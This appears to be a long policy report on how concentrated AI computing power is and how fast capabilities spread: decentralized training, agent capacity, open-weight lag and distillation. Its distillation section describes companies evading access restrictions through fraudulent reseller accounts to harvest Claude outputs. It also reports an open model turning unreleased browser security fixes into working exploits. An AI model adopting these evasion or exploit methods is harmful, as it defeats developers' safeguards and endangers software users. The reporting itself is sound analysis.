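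*Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects any such deterrence to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep making dangerous projects easier. It reaches no conclusion on whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure countries tempted to start a preventive war, for example by instructing its AI systems to respect other states' sovereignty. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to sanctions and other responses if anyone steals its models or attacks its data centres. Such a commitment, if credible, would protect American labs but weaken the threat on which MAIM depends.

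### Antitrust law and public computing

Companies that want to pool their chips without the government face antitrust law. American law forbids both agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and the companies abandoned the deal two months later. CyberScoop notes that the Department of Justice has since opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

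Courts treat joint research more leniently, weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out agreements the government has approved for national defence. A national project could therefore pool computing power that companies would struggle to pool privately.

Governments can also spread compute by giving researchers access to public machines. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100, which gives it about 0.3 per cent as much compute as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The JUPITER supercomputer in Germany has about 24,000 chips and about 1.4 per cent as much compute. An American task force proposed in 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years on a national AI research resource. At the rate OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026, it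 would spend that much in less than three weeks.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed a much larger project of up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip were a little more than twice as fast as an H100, all five together would have about as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The leading labs will have grown considerably by the time the gigafactories are finished.

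Existing public supercomputers are powerful enough to train large AI models. JUPITER, running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months if its operators turned away all other users.

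## What scattered computers can do and what needs a large fleet

A public supercomputer still has all its chips in one building. People who think computing power is too widespread for anyone to monopolise are usually thinking of hardware spread across homes, phones and small server rooms. Such hardware is a poor substitute for a data centre for training a frontier model, because the chips must exchange data constantly. It is more useful for running finished models, since separate copies can work without exchanging data.

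### How much hardware is scattered

No public count measures the world's gaming cards and phones in the same units as its data-centre chips. Epoch AI leaves Nvidia's gaming cards out of its totals, although some AI developers use them. A mid-range gaming card does AI arithmetic at perhaps 3 per cent of an H100's rated speed, so 100 million of them would equal 3 million H100e. A billion phones at half a per cent each would add 5 million. These inputs are all assumptions, and the total of 8 million could be too high or too low by a factor of three. The data-centre stock was about 44 million H100e in July 2026, so consumer hardware is probably the smaller pool, though not a trivial one.

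It is easier to put an upper limit on the computing power in small clusters of proper AI chips. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers, Chinese companies and SpaceXAI owned all but about 4 million. Large cloud companies such as CoreWeave owned some of the remainder, so universities, start-ups and ordinary businesses had less than 4 million between them.

Only a small fraction of the consumer hardware has ever worked on one problem. The largest volunteer project so far is Folding@home, whose members lend their idle computers to simulate proteins. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts its peak at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. About 6,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would match it. In 100 days, a network that fast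 could complete 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the computation used to train GPT-4, if training were as easy to share as protein simulation. But training, unlike a protein simulation, doesn't split into pieces that different people can finish separately.

Networks that pay people for the use of their hardware attract more of it than networks that rely on volunteers. Epoch AI estimates that the Bitcoin network consists of about $30 billion of equipment and buildings, enough money to build an AI data centre of about a gigawatt. Such a site could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin machines do only one kind of calculation and are useless for AI, so the comparison only indicates how much equipment strangers will assemble if a network pays them.

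### Why training is hard to scatter

In ordinary training, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how each weight should change, combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips have to update each other several times a second.

DeepSeek-V3, with its 671 billion weights, went through about 235,000 updates. Suppose its makers had trained it on machines in people's homes, with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Sending one full set of changes and receiving another, at 32 bits per weight, would take

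2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 720,000 seconds,

or about eight days. Repeating that for every update would take some 5,000 years, as Epoch AI calculates. The real run averaged one update about every 20 seconds.

Memory is the other obstacle. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its latest change and running averages of earlier changes. V3 would need nearly 11 terabytes, while a good gaming card has 24 gigabytes. Developers therefore split a large model across many chips, which exchange partial results many times during each update. The links between neighbouring chips in a data centre carry tens of thousands of times as much data per second as a home internet connection.

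Home computers also differ in speed and disconnect without warning, and some of their owners may cheat. Epoch AI expects engineers can deal with these problems, and considers slow connections the more serious technical problem.

### Training with less communication

The best-known remedy for slow connections is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It lets each site work alone for long periods:

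1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of local steps, perhaps 100, without contacting the others.
3. It then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. They apply the average to the starting weights, so that all copies match again, and begin another round.

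If M sites start from weights θ and site m ends with weights θ_m, the averaged difference is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m).

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.80. The differences, 0.10 and 0.20, average 0.15, so the shared weight becomes 0.85. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the movement from previous rounds into the new round. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, momentum produces a much better model than plain averaging.

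The original researchers used up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts communication 500-fold. V3's 5,000 years of communication would still take ten years, so developers also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an aggressive form of compression. It divides most of the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The sender keeps what it left out and adds 95 per cent of it to the next round, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent. With this compression and 30 local steps, the 5,000 years would shrink to about 14 months.

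In Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of the method, sites keep training while they exchange the model one part at a time. This can save considerable time. When Prime Intellect, a company that organises training over the internet, used the original method for its INTELLECT-1 model, the machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results.

DiLoCo becomes less efficient as more sites join. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute to match a run in one data centre. The factor of six is a guess, because nobody has tested the method on anywhere near that many sites.

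DiLoCo also doesn't solve the memory problem, because every site holds a whole copy of the model. The company Pluralis Research instead splits the model between computers, so that a machine with little memory can hold a few layers. The computers must then exchange partial results, but this becomes a smaller part of the work as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the data exchanged and quadruples the calculation between exchanges. Pluralis also compresses the partial results up to 100-fold, and it has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on a network of volunteers' computers.

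Reinforcement learning is easier to scatter than the main phase of training, because most of the work is inference and the model's attempts at a task can come from a version several updates old. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. The machines producing attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the weights. But the company trained the model's successor, INTELLECT-3, in the ordinary, centralised way.

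### The largest runs over the internet

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Three well-known models trained over the internet took much less compute. The table gives estimates for each, based on the usual six operations per weight for each token (a piece of text a little shorter than a word).

| Model | Organiser | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Share of Grok 4's run |
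|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.1% |

Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind when Lidin and colleagues published their paper in March 2026. Some frontier runs have probably since used more computing power than Grok 4's, which would make these shares even smaller.

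Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run without asking permission. The run took place on Templar, a network that uses a blockchain to coordinate participants and reward them for their computing. A program called Gauntlet checked whether each participant's changes made the model better at predicting text. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with that on other data, to catch people who copied someone else's work.

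"Suitable hardware" meant at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. That many were needed because a model with 72 billion weights, at 16 bytes per weight, takes up about 1.2 terabytes of memory, and eight B200s have 1.5. So Covenant-72B is good evidence that owners of small clusters can work together, but not much evidence about whether owners of gaming cards can.

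Covenant-72B performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in its own data centres with nearly twice as much compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent and Llama 65.6. Llama did better on some tests of common sense. These scores rule out a severe loss of quality from scattering the work, but they don't isolate its effect, because part of Covenant's success may come from better training data, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience did much worse, scoring 32.7 and 24.2 per cent on MMLU, where guessing earns about 25, although both are smaller and Consilience was unfinished.

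At the end of 2025, Templar was the largest active network that Epoch AI could find, with an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At that speed, it would have needed nearly 18 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s, or 8,000 participants with eight B200s each. If Epoch's guess about lost efficiency is right, it would take several times as many.

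The largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, though, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that both trends will continue. It judges from Folding@home and Bitcoin that networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, enough to sustain the present pace for three to six years. Even the middle of that range would require a network to attract far more hardware than volunteers have ever lent. The companies that could supply it have little reason to, because they can build data centres that do the same work more efficiently.

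Training models over the internet makes some kinds of regulation harder, even if these models never reach the frontier, because a few thousand ordinary server rooms are much harder to watch than one large data centre. The models trained this way so far are small. Training Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### Joining large data centres

The largest owners can use the same techniques to combine their own sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate development from community training over the internet. Community training spreads power by letting small owners pool their computers, while combining sites concentrates it by freeing large owners from the limits of a single location.

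Electricity is the most important of those limits. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Developers will probably build sites of several gigawatts before they resort to this. If they do spread a run out, they will have much less trouble than a volunteer network would. If Epoch's guess about lost efficiency is right, twelve sites would need about 1.6 times the compute of a single site, while 10,000 sites would need six times as much as a single site. An owner with its own fibre-optic cables can also synchronise the sites more often. Synchronising after every step is the same as ordinary training and loses no efficiency.

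*Decoupled DiLoCo* mainly addresses chip failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a fleet of 2.4 million has a failure every 13 seconds, and in ordinary training one failure can stop the whole run. The paper's method has a central program that collects changes from whichever groups of chips are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, the chips spent 40 per cent of their time on useful work when run as a single group and 86 per cent when split into 16 independent groups. The failures were simulated and the models were trained on only about a thousand real chips, so the method is unproven on a full-size run. A company with millions of chips would gain far more from it than a volunteer network would.

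### Running a model

Running a finished model takes much less coordination than training one. One copy can write software for a bank while another answers a student's question, without the two exchanging data. The copies can run in different countries over ordinary internet connections, so scattered clusters can combine their capacity in a way that they can't for training.

Separate copies of a model can run independently, but the chips running a single copy have to work together. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* compares chips on arithmetic speed, memory and links to other chips, because inference depends on all three. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them would require 59 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and every token would have to pass through all 59 in turn. If the cards were in different homes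 and each hop between them took 30 milliseconds, the model would need nearly two seconds to generate one token and about half an hour to generate a thousand.

Home computers can run smaller models, but those do less. In *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), the Belgian research centre imec tested several models on 64 coding tasks. A model small enough for a single chip solved about a third of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 each solved 40 (about 63 per cent), but GLM-5.2 needed eight B200 chips. Kimi K3 scored 86 per cent, although the tasks may have been in its training data.

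Even eight of the best chips serve only a few users. imec could run 24 sessions of GLM-5.2 at once on its eight B200s, and 16 sessions of Kimi K3 on eight of the newer B300s. Kimi K3 typically took 38 minutes per task, about eight times as long as Anthropic's commercial service. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but on these figures an organisation would need about 500 B300s to run a thousand copies at once.

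### How many agents the chips could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents the world's new chips could run. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind coding tools such as Claude Code. Because high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, they start with projected shipments of that memory from 2025 through 2027. They calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be built with it, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

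Epoch AI estimates that the hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents with frontier models. The number depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, gives 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, on the same hardware. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

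These figures describe what the hardware could do if every chip ran agents. Developers will use many chips for training and experiments, and some will sit in warehouses until there is power to run them. Customers may not want that many agents either. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the compute did paid work at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, whereas the leading developers would earn about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if their revenue kept growing fivefold annually.

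Hours are also a poor measure of what gets done. Epoch AI earlier calculated that OpenAI alone had enough compute for about 7 million digital workers, but a different method, based on how much computing the human brain does, gave only about 100,000. Today's systems can't do every part of a person's job, however many are running.

### The same weights with different numbers of chips

The estimate is more useful for comparing owners, because many of its uncertainties affect all of them equally. OpenAI used about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose a lab has the same share of the new chips, and a smaller organisation owns 1,000 GB300s, each worth about 2.5 H100e. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 180 million H100e by the end of 2027. The smaller organisation's 2,500 H100e would then be about 0.0014 per cent of the total.

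| | Lab with 10% of the chips | Owner of 1,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 18 million H100e | 2,500 H100e |
| Agents using frontier models | 3.3–17.1 million | 460–2,400 |
| Agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro | 190 million | 26,000 |

imec's measurements offer a rough check on the right-hand column. At 16 sessions of Kimi K3 for every eight B300s, a thousand chips would run 2,000, which falls inside the range for frontier models.

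The lab has about 7,200 times as many agents in every row because it has 7,200 times as many chips. Models that need less computing power to run increase both owners' totals but leave the ratio unchanged. So a thief who copied a lab's weights, or a rival who downloaded an equally good open model, could run agents as capable as the lab's but only a tiny fraction as many. The ratio can shift somewhat with the age of each owner's chips. Artificial Analysis, which measures how many coding agents a system can serve at once, found Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips well ahead of the Hopper generation that includes the H100.

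A lab cannot use all of its agents for its own goals. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025, and it rents nearly all of its chips from companies that could eventually rent them to someone else. Its advantage in output would also be smaller than 7,200-fold if its agents duplicated each other's work.

A small owner running 2,000 agents day and night would still get as many hours of work as from 8,400 full-time employees, which could be plenty for a cyberattack or a specialised research project. Keeping dangerous weights out of circulation therefore still matters, even though a thief couldn't use them to rival a lab.

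The owners outside the largest companies together had 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than twice what OpenAI used. If they all used the same open model, they could run more agents than OpenAI could with that model. They wouldn't need to coordinate for some tasks, such as using agents to find and fix flaws in their own software. But to match a leading lab's research, thousands of owners would have to take their chips off other work, agree on what to study and share what they found.

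## How capabilities reach developers with less computing power

Thousands of small owners of computing power could match a lab's agents only if they had a model as good as the lab's. They usually get one some months later. They seldom train it themselves, and most wait for a developer with a large budget, though not the largest, to publish one.

A capability can spread by six routes, and each leaves the follower with something to pay for.

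| Route | What it saves the follower | What the follower still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | Part of the price of each operation | Research, staff, data and a full training run |
| Better algorithms | Part of the operations needed | Research, staff, data and a smaller training run |
| Published or leaked ideas | Much of the search for methods that work | Tests to fill in missing details, and a training run |
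| Distillation | Much of the work of making training data, and some training compute | Access to the stronger model, a base model to train, and reinforcement learning |
| Stolen weights | The whole cost of developing the model | The theft, and chips to run the model |
| Open-weight release | The whole cost of developing the model | Chips to run the model, and any further training |

Developers who copy a model avoid the training run, but the copy soon falls behind newer models. To catch up, they have to steal the next one or wait for the next open-weight release.

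AI developers share less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Even so, rivals learn something just from seeing that a capability is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

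### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out what happens as training gets cheaper. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer invests in training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Both improvements have two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the richest developers can reach higher performance than before (the performance effect). The paper adapts this argument from a similar one about training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

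Suppose a capability costs $1 billion today and its cost falls threefold a year. After t years it costs $1 billion / 3^t.

| Years from now | Cost of today's $1 billion capability | What the model that $1 billion then buys would cost today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $3 billion |
| 2 | $111 million | $9 billion |
| 4 | $12 million | $81 billion |
| 6 | $1.4 million | $729 billion |

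A developer with $100 million has to wait 2.1 years for a capability that costs $1 billion today, one with $10 million 4.2 years, and one with $1 million 6.3 years. By the time the developer with $100 million reaches it, a rival still spending $1 billion can train a model that would cost $10 billion today. The leader therefore reaches each new capability first, including the dangerous ones, and the others follow in order of budget.

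A threefold fall in cost each year is in line with past experience. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. The company Mosaic said in 2022 that it could match GPT-3, then two years old, for a tenth of the original cost, a fall of slightly more than threefold a year.

Budgets grow too, which changes the delay. If the leader spends k times as much as the follower, both budgets grow g-fold a year and costs fall c-fold a year, the follower is behind by

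ln k / ln(c × g) years.

If the cost of reaching a given capability falls threefold a year and budgets grow 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for final training runs, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the same capability about 14 months later. If budgets stay constant, the delay is 25 months. If only the leader's budget grows, the delay gets longer every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown think leaders have raised their spending faster than others and also keep some of their better algorithms and chips to themselves. Followers would catch up if useful performance reached a ceiling, but whether it does depends on whether larger budgets keep buying better models.

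The basic model assumes that developers can use only what they train themselves. In practice, they can also distill other developers' systems or use open weights, so the real delay should be shorter than the model predicts.

### How long the delay is

Epoch AI measures AI models' capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, scores 150.

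In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points. That is also the point gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months, or 7 points, and according to *The Epoch Brief* of 1 June 2026, the gap had widened slightly. However, the 7-point and 8-point figures are hard to compare, because Epoch described the 7 points as similar to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, and in its 2026 data those two models are less than 3 points apart.

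A four-month delay may be a little short even on Epoch's own data. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so an 8-point gap would normally suggest a longer delay. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, so the delay for any single model could be wrong by months.

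The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier American models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. Breaking fully into one of the networks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

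Later figures come from Epoch AI and an independent researcher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index that covers only hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it.

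| Measurement | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | Average of the best | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly, September 2026 | Open models generally | About 7 months |
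| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The results range from three to seven months, with no clear trend. AISI measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for the open models of early and mid-2025, so the gap in hacking ability had narrowed by the following summer. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

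All of the delays in the table are much shorter than the 14 months that a tenfold difference in spending would produce through falling costs alone. On the same assumptions, a developer would be four to seven months behind if the leader spent only two or three times as much. Other routes therefore seem to help followers as much as multiplying their own compute by three to five. One comparison in Epoch's data supports this. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, with about one-eleventh of the training compute. Even if the compute needed fell threefold a year, that decline would explain only a factor of 1.7. But GPT-5's training compute is a speculative estimate, and a benchmark score measures only part of a model's ability.

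### From a server room to one machine

The strongest open models need expensive servers, so people with a single gaming card have to wait until a model small enough to run on it matches the frontier's earlier performance. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this delay at a year or less. Without open weights, someone with $100,000 to spend would have to wait more than eight years in the worked example.

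Small models come closer to matching large ones on some tasks than on others. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones, a version with 32 billion weights scored 94 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, against 97 for R1. On difficult science questions it scored 62 per cent, against 71.5 for R1. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored 84 per cent in mathematics but only 34 in science. A model that runs on a gaming card might therefore match the previous year's best models on one test and be well behind them on another.

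Epoch's estimate also predates the agents of 2026, which work on long tasks and need more memory. Meanwhile, the largest open models have become even harder to run on home computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Holding it in memory would take 59 gaming cards.

### What the measurements miss

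Researchers can compare only the models that developers let them use. If a lab works with a model privately for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight developer publishes its own model one month after finishing it, a four-month delay between the releases means the open-weight developer finished its model six months after the lab did.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company judged too dangerous for general release in April 2026, provides a partial check on how quickly open models catch up. AISI recorded one of its largest jumps in hacking ability with this model, and warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would match the jump. By September, an American frontier developer was reporting that the newest open model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. In a joint report from the House Homeland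 Security Committee (2026), the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees note that this took about five months, and conclude that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in hacking. Barry measured a gap of six to seven months in October on a broader set of tests, which gives less support to that conclusion.

The measured delay also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten when they are private. Developers can train on public questions or similar ones, and those trying to catch up have good reason to do so if they are judged by their scores. In its announcement of Kimi K3, Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing, and the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them.

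The gap may be larger on long tasks. GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's simulated networks than on its short tasks, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer networks to test on. A model that matches a four-month-old one can still be much less capable than the best current models. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models of the day.

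An average can also hide jumps. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a frontier lab jumped ahead, then the others worked out what it had done and closed the gap. On this view, a follower that has nearly caught up can fall far behind as soon as there is another breakthrough.

Benchmarks usually leave out price, which can also make the followers' models look worse than they are. At advertised prices, one long attempt on AISI's networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These models are also capable outside of tests. In October 2026, Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks for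 roughly $1,000 each.

### The evidence on distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

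Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. Most of the requests were about programming, using software tools and step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and also used it to grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

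These claims come from Anthropic, the accuser, which uses them to argue for the export controls it already supported. The company says it traced the accounts through network addresses, technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' answers.

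It is harder to tell how much the answers helped. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have gathered about 100 billion tokens, or some 7,700 per exchange. That is a lot, since around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into another model. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were the same length, they would have produced only 1.2 billion tokens. The exchanges Anthropic reported could therefore account for a good deal of MiniMax's progress but much less of DeepSeek's.

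Epoch AI has only patchy evidence on how much compute distillation saves. On one mathematics benchmark, distillation can replace more than 90% of the compute used in the main phase of training, but it saves much less across a broad range of tasks. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can make up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less. The measured delays imply a similar factor of three to five, although that factor also includes the effect of borrowed ideas.

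Distillation also leaves the follower with much work to do. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch cites, argues that a model needs its own large-scale trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. The follower must build the practice tasks and pay for the chips to run them. Despite its exchanges with Claude, MiniMax still spent most of its research compute on work other than final training runs.

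### If the leaders stopped releasing models

A lab that kept its best model to itself would stop others from distilling that model. But chips and algorithms would keep improving, researchers would still change jobs, and the followers could still train on their own models' outputs. If the followers lost the whole three- to fivefold benefit they now get from the leaders, a delay of four to seven months would grow to about 14 months. The delay would stay at that length as long as both sides' budgets grew at the same rate and the leaders' improvements in algorithms eventually reached everyone.

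Those conditions may not hold. A follower that cannot see a new product may not know what to imitate, and leaders can use their private models to speed up their research. American companies are also building data centres on a scale that Chinese companies will struggle to match because they are short of chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap in compute is unlikely to narrow much over two or three years, and quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as suggesting that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

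Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a real test of whether withholding a model keeps others from catching up. Anthropic withheld it from general release, but an open model still approached it on one kind of task within about five months. However, Anthropic had made the model's abilities known and was still selling other strong models, so developers trying to catch up had both a target and a source of training data. A lab that hid everything would be harder to follow, but it would have no customers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can pay for its chips without customers. Selling the best models only to chosen customers is a more practical way to slow distillation.

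People without large budgets have more to fear from the followers changing their policy. Such people depend on a few companies that can afford to train a strong model and are willing to give it away, and those companies change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private in April 2026. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed models, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's R1 succeeded. The congressional chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If open releases stopped, someone with $1 million would again have to wait for training costs to fall, which takes more than six years in the worked example.

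### American companies and Chinese models

For now, Chinese open models are spreading quickly. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had more adapted versions than any other model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China.

The chairmen's joint report, published on 20 November 2026, describes how this reaches American businesses. Their committees began the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, and later added the delivery company DoorDash. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that the Chinese models appeal because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform well. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported that Airbnb's chief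 executive had called Qwen "fast and cheap".

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, but the public learned this only after an outside programmer recognised the Moonshot model.

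The chairmen compare this with the Huawei equipment that American telephone networks bought because it was cheap, and that Congress later paid billions to replace. They warn of models that behave in ways ordinary tests do not detect, and of growing dependence on Chinese suppliers. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer does. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, but said it could replace most of the others almost at once. Dependence on future versions is a more serious worry, since some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate terms. Three companies are a small sample, though the chairmen also had classified briefings.

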